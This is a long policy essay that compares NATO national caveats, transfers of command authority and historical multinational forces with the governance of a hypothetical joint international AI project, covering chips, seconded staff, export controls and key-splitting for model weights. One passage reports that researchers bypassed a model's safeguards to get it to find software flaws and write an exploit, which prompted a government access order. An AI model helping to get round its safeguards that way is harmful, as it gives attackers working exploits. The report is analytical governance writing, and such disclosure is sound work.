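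Canada imposed fewer caveats after it got a minority government in 2004, although a minority government ought to have meant more. This was because the opposition parties could not unite and the prime minister left the matter to the chief of the defence staff. General Ray Henault, chief until 2005, was cautious because of Somalia, where Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death in 1993. His successor, Rick Hillier, had commanded ISAF and had needed to ask Ottawa before he could overrule the colonel in charge of the Canadian contingent. He had nicknamed the contingent the "CAN'T BATs", a pun on NATO's abbreviation for a Canadian battalion. Under Hillier, officers in the field could act first and explain later.

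Denmark had a coalition and loose caveats, while Spain and Romania had tight caveats without a coalition. Turkey is a doubtful case for the theory. *Comparing Caveats* groups it with the coalitions, but a single party had governed it since before NATO took over ISAF, and the 2014 book moves it to the other group. With that change, five of the nine countries without a coalition ended with loose caveats, compared with one of the seven with one. Tight caveats were almost as common without a coalition (three of nine) as with one (three of seven). The theory therefore predicts loose caveats better than tight ones.

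The part about individual leaders is less well tested. Saideman and Auerswald developed it from the same interviews they used to illustrate it, and almost any decision can look consistent with something in a leader's past, though Henault later agreed that Somalia had influenced him.

They also tested three rival explanations, including the threat each country faced. If threat mattered most, the countries attacked by terrorists linked to al-Qaeda should have fought with the fewest restrictions. The United States and Britain fit this pattern, but Spain kept tight restrictions despite losing 191 people in 2004, and Poland had loose ones although it had suffered no such attack.

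Saideman and Auerswald also reject public opinion as a systematic explanation, although their own figures partly support it. None of the seven countries with support above 40% had tight caveats, while four of the seven below 40% did. The 40% cutoff is convenient in hindsight and the sample is tiny, but unpopularity looks like a better guide to tight caveats than the type of government does. It is a poor guide to changes over time, since Canada and France loosened their restrictions while support was flat or falling. In Canada, loosening them may even have reduced support, because heavier fighting made the war less popular.

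The last rival explanation is military culture. Germany's aversion to war after 1945 clearly shaped its mandates, and its strict separation of army and police meant German instructors had to train Afghan police on military bases. But culture changes slowly, so it doesn't easily explain why Canada's practice changed within about a year of Hillier's appointment.

### Would the troops have come without caveats?

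Defenders of caveats argue that states unable to restrict how their troops are used would often send none. NATO decides by consensus, and its members are free to refuse its requests for troops. Auerswald and Saideman argue that if members had to take part in every operation, they would vote against most of them. De Hoop Scheffer told reporters at Riga that NATO had never seen an operation without caveats. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness who had been in Kabul in 2004 called national control both "completely legitimate" and "a huge problem".

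A refusal can even protect the whole coalition. In 1999 a British general refused an American commander's order to block the runways at Pristina airport against Russian troops, saying he would not start a third world war for him.

The defence is convincing for Germany, where the Bundestag could have refused to send anyone. It is much weaker for Canada before 2005, because the generals in Ottawa set those restrictions and parliament had not demanded them as a condition of sending troops. Canada later dropped most of them and kept fighting until 2011. Denmark's coalition government managed to send troops to one of the most dangerous provinces with few restrictions.

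Restricted troops were also useful, despite their nickname. A German battalion that could not leave the north could still hold it, so NATO did not have to find another battalion to do so. But the arrangement depended on the north staying quiet, and in 2009 the American surge in the south began to push insurgents into the German area.

National caveats, the limits that allies place on how NATO may use their forces, are still a problem for the alliance. Tidey (2025), in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response*, reports that some allies let their pilots shoot down an intruder on radar evidence, while others require them to see it first. Rafael Loss, an analyst she quotes, thought it "far-fetched" that caveats would soon disappear, because they concern citizens dying or killing on NATO's behalf.

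### The same restrictions on chips, staff and data

No record of caveats exists for AI, so the cases below are hypothetical and the comparison with soldiers is only an analogy. Suppose ten members each contribute 8,000 chips and fifty researchers to a joint AI project.

If one member bars its fifty researchers from military work, they can easily avoid military tasks, but a method they invent to make training more efficient will help a military model as much as a civilian one. Germany had a similar difficulty with the aerial photographs it took for ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. Its mandate excluded the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation, so it could not pass on photographs that might be useful there. The United States and Britain belonged to both operations, so in practice some ISAF members may have received nothing. An AI project would need to settle whether the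 ban covers only what the researchers do or also what others do with their results. A ban that covered both would keep the researchers' code out of most shared work.

Five members reserve their chips for civilian training runs, which leaves 40,000 chips without restrictions. If the other members want to train a defence model on 30,000 chips, the project can move its civilian work onto the reserved ones. The caveat then doesn't limit what the project can do, because the reserved chips free others for the defence model. If the defence model needs 50,000 chips, the project is 10,000 short. A government that objects to military AI on principle would get little from this caveat unless the project was short of unrestricted chips.

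Another member offers hospital records that are not allowed to leave the country. Like the German mentors, the data cannot move with the work. The project could send a copy of the model to computers in that country, train it there, and bring back only the changes to its weights. This would be slower. Models also sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so lawyers would have to decide whether bringing back the changes counts as exporting data.

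Export licences that a government can suspend are closest to the duty to call home. Chips already in the data centre would keep running after a suspension, but replacements and expansions would stop. Staff might also avoid research that they expect the exporting government to dislike, which would be an unwritten, soft caveat.

Suppose the ten members plan a run that needs all 80,000 chips for 90 days, after which the chips are committed to other work. Just before it starts, one member learns that the model's purpose is to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks, and it objects. If it withholds its 8,000 chips, the others can complete 90% of the planned training by the deadline. If everyone waits two weeks while the member consults its parliament, only 76 days remain, enough for 84%. Waiting more than nine days would therefore lose more training than going ahead without the objector,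 assuming that the work divides evenly and idle chips have no other use.

A model with 90% of its planned training would probably be nearly as good, so this member could not stop the run just by withholding chips. It also has to object early, because by day 60 its chips will already have helped to shape the weights, and nobody can remove their contribution.

The members might compromise by training a general model together and letting those who want a cyber-weapon adapt the model later on their own chips. This resembles the conditions a reluctant coalition party accepts, and it could save the joint training run. But a member that objected to the weapon would still have paid for most of its abilities.

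Craddock's complaint about accumulation would also apply. If each of the ten members independently objected to one proposed run in twenty, the project would have all ten members' chips for only about 60% of its runs. If each objected to one in ten, that share would fall to 35%.

The project could reduce the damage by requiring members to put their caveats in writing before it decides how large a data centre to build, and by treating silence as consent after, say, three days. Coalition governments would find that deadline hard to meet. Saideman and Auerswald list Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, three of the seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative, as having coalition governments. Lifting a caveat that such a government had agreed to would require the consent of several parties.

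## What governments hand to a joint command and what they keep

Governments can restrict or recall their troops because they never hand over complete authority. NATO has exact terms for how much authority they hand over. A joint AI project would need similar terms for the researchers and managers its members send.

### Four levels of command

NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's senior doctrine, sets out several degrees of authority. These are the most useful for comparison, from widest to narrowest.

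| Level | What the commander may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give orders on every part of operations and administration | Exists only inside a country's own forces |
| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units, move forces between formations and delegate authority | No responsibility for administration |
| Operational control | Direct units in specific missions, usually limited by function, time or place | Cannot split a unit and use its parts separately, or run its administration and supply |
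| Tactical control | Direct movements in detail, usually on the spot | Covers only what an assigned task requires |

No NATO commander has full command of allied troops, because governments delegate only operational command or operational control. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) explains the difference. Under operational command, the alliance's top commander can use a unit anywhere in his area. Under operational control, he can use it only within the plan the allies approved, and normally cannot split it up. He could send a lent brigade to hold a river crossing in that plan, but normally could not give its artillery to a neighboring brigade.

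### From the capital to the commander and back

A transfer of authority begins with the North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat. Once the Council backs an operation, governments offer units, and NATO or the contributing country checks their training and records any caveats. The Council then issues an execution directive, and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) issues an activation order. Each government trains and controls its forces alone until it signs them over at an assembly area or port, on conditions it sets.

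SACEUR passes the authority down to the commanders who will use the troops. No commander can delegate more authority than they received, so a condition set by the Dutch or Italian government binds every headquarters below. The handover can be quick, and the U.S. Navy describes exercises that test it at short notice.

The troops stay in a national chain of command that runs alongside NATO's and handles discipline. Britain normally appoints a national contingent commander and, according to NATO, keeps contacts inside the joint headquarters to retain oversight.

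Suppose a government has lent a company of soldiers to a NATO commander, who orders it to a village outside its agreed area. The government's senior officer, who holds the "red card", checks the order against the government's instructions. He can let the company go, refuse, or call his capital. If he refuses, the NATO commander can change the order, find another unit or take the dispute to a higher headquarters, but cannot punish the company for staying where it is.

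When an operation ends, the troops normally go home in planned stages. The contributing countries have the final say on rotation, so a government can let a unit finish its tour and send no replacement. A government that wants to leave sooner can cancel the authority it delegated and use its full command to order its troops home. NATO can ask for more time, but it cannot overrule the order.

SACEUR has always been an American officer who also heads the US European Command, according to CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels. This gives the United States an advantage no other ally has, because it lends its troops to a commander who also answers to Washington. In February 2026, NATO (2026) announced that Europeans would gradually take over all three of its joint force commands, which lead operations in a crisis. The United States will keep the post of SACEUR and lead all three theatre commands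 for land, air and sea.

### Does integration prevent recall?

Legal authority to recall troops may matter less if the troops can no longer work alone. Three cases of increasingly close integration in NATO suggest that such integration makes recall more awkward but not impossible.

In March 1966, President Charles de Gaulle told the United States that France would leave NATO's integrated command. France stayed in the alliance, which the treaty did not allow it to quit before 1969, but nothing in the treaty required it to keep its divisions under an allied general. French forces in Germany left NATO command on 1 July, and foreign headquarters and bases had until 1 April 1967 to leave France.

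The integration had been shallow. The allies shared headquarters, plans and air defences, but French divisions had French commanders and supplies, so France could recall them with little more than an order. The fourteen other allies lost airfields, depots and supply lines from the Atlantic ports. They moved the supreme headquarters to Belgium and the Fontainebleau headquarters to the Netherlands, and the integrated command continued without France. The United States also took back the nuclear warheads it had kept for French units in Germany.

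After France withdrew from the integrated command, French troops stayed in Germany under a bilateral agreement, and in 1967 French and NATO generals planned how their forces might fight together in a war. France rejoined the command in 2009. Moving the allied headquarters out of France was easier because the allies had a year's warning and plenty of other territory, and because a headquarters is mostly people and communications equipment. A data centre that needs as much electricity as a city would be harder to move in a year.

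The Netherlands and Germany have gone further. The Dutch army put its airmobile brigade into a German division in 2014, its mechanised brigade into another in 2016 and its light brigade into a third in 2023. The Dutch government still decides whether Dutch soldiers go to war. A German tank battalion that includes a Dutch company also serves under the Dutch mechanised brigade. The Netherlands had given up its own tanks in 2011 to save money, so it leased some from Germany for the company.

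If the Netherlands recalled its three brigades, it would have no division headquarters for them. The German divisions would each lose a brigade but would keep their German ones. If Germany recalled the tank battalion, the Dutch army would lose the only tanks it can currently use. In 2025 the Netherlands ordered 46 new tanks for a battalion of its own, mainly because of Russia, but the order will also make it less dependent on Germany. No political crisis has yet tested the arrangement, so it is evidence of what each army would lose in a recall, but not of how either government would behave.

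The two countries' joint headquarters, 1 German-Netherlands Corps, works with Estonia and Latvia on the same terms. It would command designated forces there if NATO had to defend them, while Estonia and Latvia keep national responsibility for their own troops.

NATO's AWACS radar aircraft are the closest of the three to a joint AI project, because the allies own the equipment together. In 2011 the fleet had 17 aircraft, based in western Germany and registered in Luxembourg. Each flew with a crew from several countries, and about a third of all crew members were German. Germany had abstained in the UN vote on the Libya operation, and it ordered its crew members off the flights when NATO took on the operation that March.

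Germany could recall its crew members but not its share of the jointly owned aircraft. The other countries replaced the German crew members and kept flying, and Britain, France and the United States had similar aircraft of their own. Within days, the German parliament agreed to send up to 300 personnel for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which freed other allies' crews. Joint ownership therefore kept the aircraft available, and Germany felt it owed its partners something for withdrawing its personnel.

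Mixed crews helped keep Germany in a joint operation in April 1993, when its Constitutional Court refused to order German crews off the AWACS aircraft that were about to help enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia. One of the court's reasons was that Germans made up more than 30% of the personnel, so pulling them out would endanger the operation and damage the allies' trust. The following year, however, the same court ruled that armed deployments need parliament's approval, which gave parliament a way to keep German crews at home. In 2008 the court held that this rule had applied to AWACS flights over Turkey in 2003.

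### The European army that France proposed and rejected

The European Defence Community was a much more determined attempt to end national control. France proposed it in 1950, when the United States wanted to rearm West Germany and many French people were horrified at the idea of a new German army. Under the plan, German soldiers would serve in a European army instead. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty in May 1952.

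The plan in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), an unofficial translation, barred members from keeping national armed forces, apart from exceptions such as colonial garrisons, troops in Berlin and bodyguards for heads of state. All other troops would wear a common uniform. A board of nine commissioners, with at most two from any country, would run the army, and NATO's supreme commander would have it at his disposal.

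The treaty would have bound the army's members for fifty years, or until 2004 if the army had come into being in 1954. Its general provisions included no right to withdraw. If the NATO treaty lapsed or NATO's membership changed fundamentally before Europe became a federation, the army's members would only have had to examine the new situation together.

A government could still get some of its troops back temporarily. It needed the agreement of NATO's supreme commander, who was American, to use them for an emergency in a colony. An international mission also required the approval of two-thirds of the council of ministers. The rule on disturbances at home was much looser. The commissioners had to release as many of a country's troops as the situation required, and the council only had to be informed. A government that wanted its army back might have found that provision useful, although the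 commissioners could have disputed how many soldiers it needed.

The army's structure also made it harder for a government to recall its troops. The basic land unit would have up to about 13,000 soldiers in peacetime, all from one country, so it could easily obey its own government. But the treaty made it depend on multinational formations above it for supplies and maintenance. A government that called the unit home would have had little means of keeping it fuelled and equipped.

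Four of the six signatories ratified the treaty (ALCIDE, 2025), and Italy was waiting for France. On 30 August 1954, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 not to debate it further, so the treaty never took effect.

French deputies voted against the European Defence Community treaty for different reasons. Gaullists would not give up the French army, while Communists opposed any Western alliance that rearmed Germany. Britain had declined to join, which would have left France as the main counterweight to Germany. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended since the treaty was signed, so the Soviet threat seemed less urgent. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France did not stake his government on the vote.

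Four months later, the same Assembly narrowly agreed to let West Germany into NATO with a national army, so hostility to German rearmament cannot be the whole explanation. The main differences were that France would keep its own army and that Britain had now promised to keep troops on the continent. It is hard to say which persuaded more deputies, but they accepted German rearmament more readily than giving up a national French army.

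France soon used the control it had kept. A revolt began in Algeria in November 1954, and over the next two years France moved there much of the army it had assigned to NATO. The rejected treaty would have required France to ask an American general before moving those troops.

The idea has returned as European governments have come to doubt American protection. ALCIDE, a group of scholars and policymakers, proposed in 2025 that Europe use the old treaty as its benchmark for a common defence.

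### Ships that no country could take home

The Multilateral Force, which the United States first proposed in 1960, was to be a fleet armed with American Polaris nuclear missiles and owned by NATO or by the countries that paid for it. Each ship would have sailors from several of those countries. A government could order its own sailors ashore, but it could not easily withdraw a ship with other countries' sailors aboard.

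According to Time's *Multibafflement*, most Europeans thought the best argument for the fleet was that it would give West Germany a voice in nuclear strategy and might stop it from building its own bomb. The fleet was also meant to keep the United States, the lead state, committed to Europe. An American memo in the National Security Archive suggested arguing that the fleet would make a US nuclear withdrawal from Europe less likely, but warned that the argument needed care because it could imply that existing guarantees were weak.

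Washington first offered submarines, then switched to 25 surface ships with eight missiles each, at a cost of about $500 million a year. In July 1963, McGeorge Bundy passed on President Kennedy's request for a study of an experimental ship with a mixed crew (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 253*, 1963). The US Navy chose a destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*. For 18 months, about half of its crew came from other NATO navies, and The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* says the trial helped validate the idea. But the home navies still set their sailors' pay, and each nation's senior officer on board had a role in discipline. The trial showed that sailors from different navies could run a ship together, but it could not test what they would do if their governments gave them conflicting orders in a nuclear crisis.

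Field Marshal Montgomery was not persuaded. "You might as well man a ship with a party of politicians," he told the House of Lords, according to Time.

The larger problem was who could fire the missiles. Each partner would have a veto, so a country that could not take its ship home could still stop everyone from using the fleet. The Europeans would pay for weapons they could not fire without American consent. In talks recorded by the National Security Archive, Patrick Gordon Walker, the British foreign secretary, told the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that equality with the Germans depended on control, not on who manned the ships. He did acknowledge the force of McNamara's argument that a mixed crew would make it hard to keep secrets.

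Other governments did little to save the plan. Kustnetsov describes in *The Multilateral Force debates* how de Gaulle rejected it in January 1963 and instead offered Germany a part in France's own nuclear force. Britain would contribute only national forces, and its defence minister insisted in Parliament that it had never committed itself to the surface ships (Hansard, *Mixed Manned Nuclear Force*). The Soviet Union objected to any arrangement that brought Germans near nuclear weapons, which made the fleet an obstacle to the non-proliferation talks.

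Kennedy had feared as early as February 1963 that the project might collapse and discredit the United States, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. In December 1964 his successor, Lyndon Johnson, stopped pressing the allies to accept it. West Germany eventually got a seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, created in 1966, where it could discuss strategy without sharing ownership of any missiles.

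### What Britain kept at Nassau

Britain obtained the same kind of missile on different terms. In December 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had planned to buy for its bombers. Kennedy and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed on a replacement at a meeting in Nassau, in the Bahamas. According to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, the United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads, and Britain would build the warheads and the submarines. Britain would assign the submarines to NATO and use them to defend the alliance, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

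Peter Thorneycroft, who had prepared the Concorde agreement and was now defence minister, claimed that Britain had "an absolute right" to use the weapons for any purpose in such a case, and said that the decision was for the British government alone (Hansard, 1963). British crews would sail the submarines, so Britain could use that right without anyone's help, at least in the short run, but over the longer term it depended on the United States for missiles.

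*Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, described the two designs existing side by side. Britain could withdraw its bombers and the United States its submarines when they thought their supreme interests required it, but the mixed-crew ships would belong to the group. Hansard's *NATO Nuclear Force* records that when Macmillan was asked whether other countries would get the same right as Britain, he replied that the Nassau agreement had not specified their terms.

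The UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* took effect in April 1963. The historian Matthew Jones counts separating the sale from the mixed-crew fleet as a key achievement of the British negotiators. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968. Britain still assigns its nuclear submarines to NATO and has never publicly invoked the exception.

The right of recall was only one reason the Nassau agreement produced working submarines while the Multilateral Force produced none. Britain already had nuclear weapons and shipyards that could build submarines, and only two governments had to agree to the deal. Still, probably no British government would have accepted Polaris without the right of recall.

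A similar exception in a joint AI project might let a government take back its chips in an emergency that it alone defined. Like an exit clause, this could persuade a cautious government to join. The other members could use its chips in normal times but could not count on them in a crisis that threatened everyone, when several governments might claim the exception at once.

### Seconded researchers and the project's own employees

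A joint AI project could get its researchers in two ways. Member states could send them on secondment, so that their home ministries or national laboratories would still employ, pay and promote them. Or the project could hire them itself, as CERN does with its permanent staff.

A government that seconds researchers to a joint project keeps the equivalent of full command over them, as it would if it lent a battalion, and the project's director gets only the authority that government delegates. With the equivalent of operational control, the director could put a team of fifty researchers on an agreed training run but could not divide them among other teams or move them to a different model. Research plans change too often for that to work well, so the director would need at least the equivalent of operational command to reassign people as results came in.

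Staff employed by the project would have no government post at home to which a minister could recall them. Article 100 of the UN Charter also bars UN staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The European Defence Community would have applied nearly the same rule to its commissioners.

Governments have found ways around Article 100 of the UN Charter. The Soviet Union generally seconded its citizens to the UN for fixed terms, so Moscow still controlled their careers. In February 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet programme officer at the UN in New York, applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet government posts. His UN superiors thought well of his work, but the UN let his contract expire at the end of the year. He lost his case before the UN's staff tribunal, and in 1987 the International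 Court of Justice let the judgment stand.

The United States put pressure on UN staff it had not seconded. In 1952 and 1953 the UN dismissed a number of Americans who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communism. The staff tribunal later ruled in favour of eleven of them, and most received compensation instead of getting their jobs back.

A government can also restrict what its citizens do for private employers. In October 2022 the United States began requiring American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. Some left their jobs at Chinese companies, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A similar order could deprive a joint AI laboratory of many of its staff, even if the project employed everyone directly. Staff who defied the order would risk prosecution if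 they ever went home.

Direct employment would therefore protect a project well against a minister who wanted his country's researchers for a national programme, but less well against a legislature willing to criminalise their work. Researchers who wanted to stay would also have a contract and a salary that did not depend on their government. The project could also arrange residence permits for them and their families in advance, so that they would keep the right to live near the laboratory if their country withdrew.

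If the project's director also ran an American national laboratory, as NATO's SACEUR also commands American forces, the United States could influence daily decisions that never came to a vote. Other members might accept this in return for American chips, as NATO's European members have long accepted an American SACEUR in return for American protection. If they refused, the project could bar its managers from holding any national post.

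The European Defence Community's rules also barred former commissioners, for three years, from taking work that the Community's court judged incompatible with their old job. The court could take away the pension of anyone who did. Three years is a long time in AI, and losing a pension would probably not deter a researcher with secrets to sell. A joint project might do better to pay departing staff a full salary for a year or so while they stayed out of competing laboratories. Like the secrecy agreements proposed for MAGIC, this would do little against a government that wanted the secrets.

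### What mixed teams would and would not prevent

Mixed teams would make it difficult for one country to misuse a joint data centre in secret. If every shift included operators from at least three countries, a host government could not run its own model overnight without the foreign operators noticing. Those operators would also know what the centre normally did, which would help their governments judge the host's explanation when something unusual happened.

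They would also limit the damage from a recall. Suppose ten members each supply six of a data centre's sixty operators, and the centre needs 48 to keep running. Two members could recall their staff without stopping it, but a third recall would shut it down. This assumes the skills are evenly spread. If four of the five engineers who can repair the training software are French, a French recall could stop the work, even though France supplies only a tenth of the staff. The project would have to count nationalities within each speciality as well as across the whole staff.

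The members would then have to decide how many countries' operators must approve a training run. If every country's operator had to agree, each government would have the veto that made the Multilateral Force so unattractive. If seven of the ten were enough, three could leave or object without stopping the run, but each government would have to accept that its partners could use its chips against its wishes.

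Mixed teams would offer much less protection against a seizure. The ships of the Multilateral Force could have stayed at sea, beyond the reach of any one country's police, but a data centre has to stand on some country's territory. Foreign operators could not keep soldiers out of the building, though they could raise the alarm and perhaps shut the machines down, and the host government would lose some goodwill abroad if it arrested them.

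Mixing the staff would make secrets harder to keep. If people from ten countries work close to the model weights, ten governments have someone they could persuade or threaten, and one successful theft is enough. McNamara's worry about mixed crews would apply more strongly here, because a thief could copy the weights without seizing the facility that holds them. The project could keep most staff away from the weights, but it would then be hurt most by losing one of the few people with access to a recall or a bribe.

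The project would also need replacements for recalled staff. In 2011, Germany's allies had trained crews ready to take over. In the example above, the centre can lose two countries' operators only because it employs twelve more than it needs, and it would have to pay those twelve even in years when no country recalled its staff.

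## Who holds the chips, the model weights and the know-how

A mixed staff cannot keep a host government's soldiers out of a data centre, though the soldiers would have no legal right to take anything inside. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, makes the project itself the owner of every model it builds. But a host that seized the data centre would have a working machine, and the project's ownership would only give the other members a claim to argue in court.

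Iran and France did not settle their dispute over Eurodif's uranium until 1991, when the uranium was still as useful as ever. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a dispute ended. In June 2026 America's allies saw how quickly they could lose access to a model whose weights they did not hold.

### The June 2026 access order

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. At 5:21pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US government to cut off every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners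 inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* relays a press report that some of the officials involved later thought the alarming document was misleading. In a copy of the letter seen by Reuters (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard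 Lutnick gave a broader reason for the order, citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

Legally, the order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)) allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

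Lawyers doubted that these grounds were enough. The second ground concerns particular countries, yet the order also covered Canadians and Germans. The Commerce Department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes between using a model and having direct access to its weights. Someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights, so it is a stretch to call this a release of the technology. Direct access to the weights probably is a release. A foreign partner with a copy of the weights would therefore have had a weaker legal case than Anthropic's ordinary customers, but its copy would have kept running on its own machines, whatever the letter required.

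On 26 June the department eased the order to let certain trusted partners and their foreign staff use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 differently, making a request instead of issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to start with a small set of approved partners, and described this as the first such request before a release. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) counted around 20 companies and reported that the government had approved them. The limit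 excluded most Americans as well as foreigners.

It ended in July. Late on the 7th, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on the 9th. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was formally right, because an executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing of AI models.

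Europeans paid more attention to the Anthropic order. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that the order had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated it as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. IAPP's commentary instead treated the episode as a security problem that lacked proper rules. That is probably the better reading of the motive, since the order followed a report of a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government lifted it after Anthropic had trained the model's filters to block that method. But the motive would have mattered little to a hospital in Lyon that relied on the model.

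A joint project could be more exposed than Anthropic's customers were. If it trained its models in the United States, a similar letter could lock out every seconded Dutch or Japanese researcher in one evening, even if their governments hadn't recalled them. The Anthropic order also harmed the country that issued it, because the company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. If a joint project gave each member its own accounts, the host could avoid that harm by cutting off one member without affecting the others.

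### Forethought's safeguards against the lead state

Forethought's plan guards against the United States building AGI with its partners' help and then taking full control of the data centres. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips.

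Votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from frontier training, and 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies, which would get profits but no votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

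The plan's summary requires the founders' agreement, but its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. If the treaty counts votes as a share of all equity, the United States needs about 15 more percentage points, which it could get from later members without persuading any founder. If the treaty counts only equity that carries votes, the United States might not need anyone else's support. For example, if companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 voting points, which is exactly two-thirds.

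Neither version would let the others outvote the United States. With 52%, it could block any major decision, including one to enforce the treaty against itself. Forethought therefore adds three physical safeguards. Half of the project's compute would be in founder countries other than the United States. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to shutdown switches at the data centres. And "if technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed.

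| Action | What it takes | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the others do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half of the votes | Yes | No |
| Major decision (summary version) | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | No | No |
| Unlock the weights | Six founders | No | Yes |
| Shut down a data centre | One founder, on the plainest reading | Yes | Yes |

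### How to split a key

The usual way to require six founders to cooperate is to encrypt the weights with a long secret number, the key, and then split the key among the founders. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is 7. The line y = 7 + 3x meets the vertical axis at 7, and three holders each get one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can recover the key. The first two, for example, see that y rises by 3 when x rises by 1, so they subtract 3 from 10 to find that y is 7 at x = 0. One holder alone cannot work out the key, because lines of every slope pass through a single point.

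With ordinary arithmetic, the first holder's point could still reveal a little about the key. If she knew that the slope was positive, she would know that the key was below 10. Real systems avoid this by using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, as hours wrap round at twelve. If the numbers wrap at 11, each of the eleven possible slopes through her point gives a different key from 0 to 10, so her point doesn't rule out any key.

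To require six holders, the founders would replace the line with a curve that has six unknown numbers in it:

y = key + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + a<sub>3</sub>x<sup>3</sup> + a<sub>4</sub>x<sup>4</sup> + a<sub>5</sub>x<sup>5</sup>

It takes six points to determine this curve. Each of the nine founders would get one point and could also store the whole encrypted file, which is useless without the key. The founders would have to generate the key jointly, because a single official who created it could keep a copy.

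Under this six-of-nine rule, the United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, even though it has most of the votes. Any four founders could block the unlocking, since only five would be left. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% of the equity evenly, four of them could do this with a combined stake of about 7.5%.

The rule also works against the United States, because any six of the other eight founders could unlock the model and run it in their own half of the data centres. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States. An American administration that had paid for half the project might well refuse to sign on those terms, or insist that its share of the key always be one of the six.

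Withdrawal makes the weights harder to unlock, because members take their shares of the key with them. The project could still unlock its weights after losing three founders, but not after losing four. At the rate of defection from past military coalitions, the chance that four or more of the eight smaller founders would leave is about 1.4% if each decides independently, and about 25% if they form two blocs of four and the members of each bloc stay or leave together. After each departure, the remaining founders should unlock the weights and encrypt them again under a new key, while at least six are still willing to do so.

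### Decrypted weights and seized buildings

Nobody can train or run a model while it is locked, because the chips have to work with the weights in readable form. If the project offered the model to its members every day, six founders would unlock it once, and readable copies would sit on thousands of chips for months. Key splitting protects backups, old models and a new model waiting for approval, but it does much less for the model in use, which is the one a host would most want to take.

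Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *Part III* of a series on security features for AI chips that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Some processors can keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, so the building's owner cannot simply copy the memory. The other members would then be trusting the chip's designer, most likely an American company.

A host could also seize the whole data centre while it was running. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the Defense Production Act, which lets a US president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, the Act might be enough to bring the compute for frontier training under government control. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support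 from Congress or the courts. A long legal fight would not help the other members much if federal officers occupied the data centre in the meantime.

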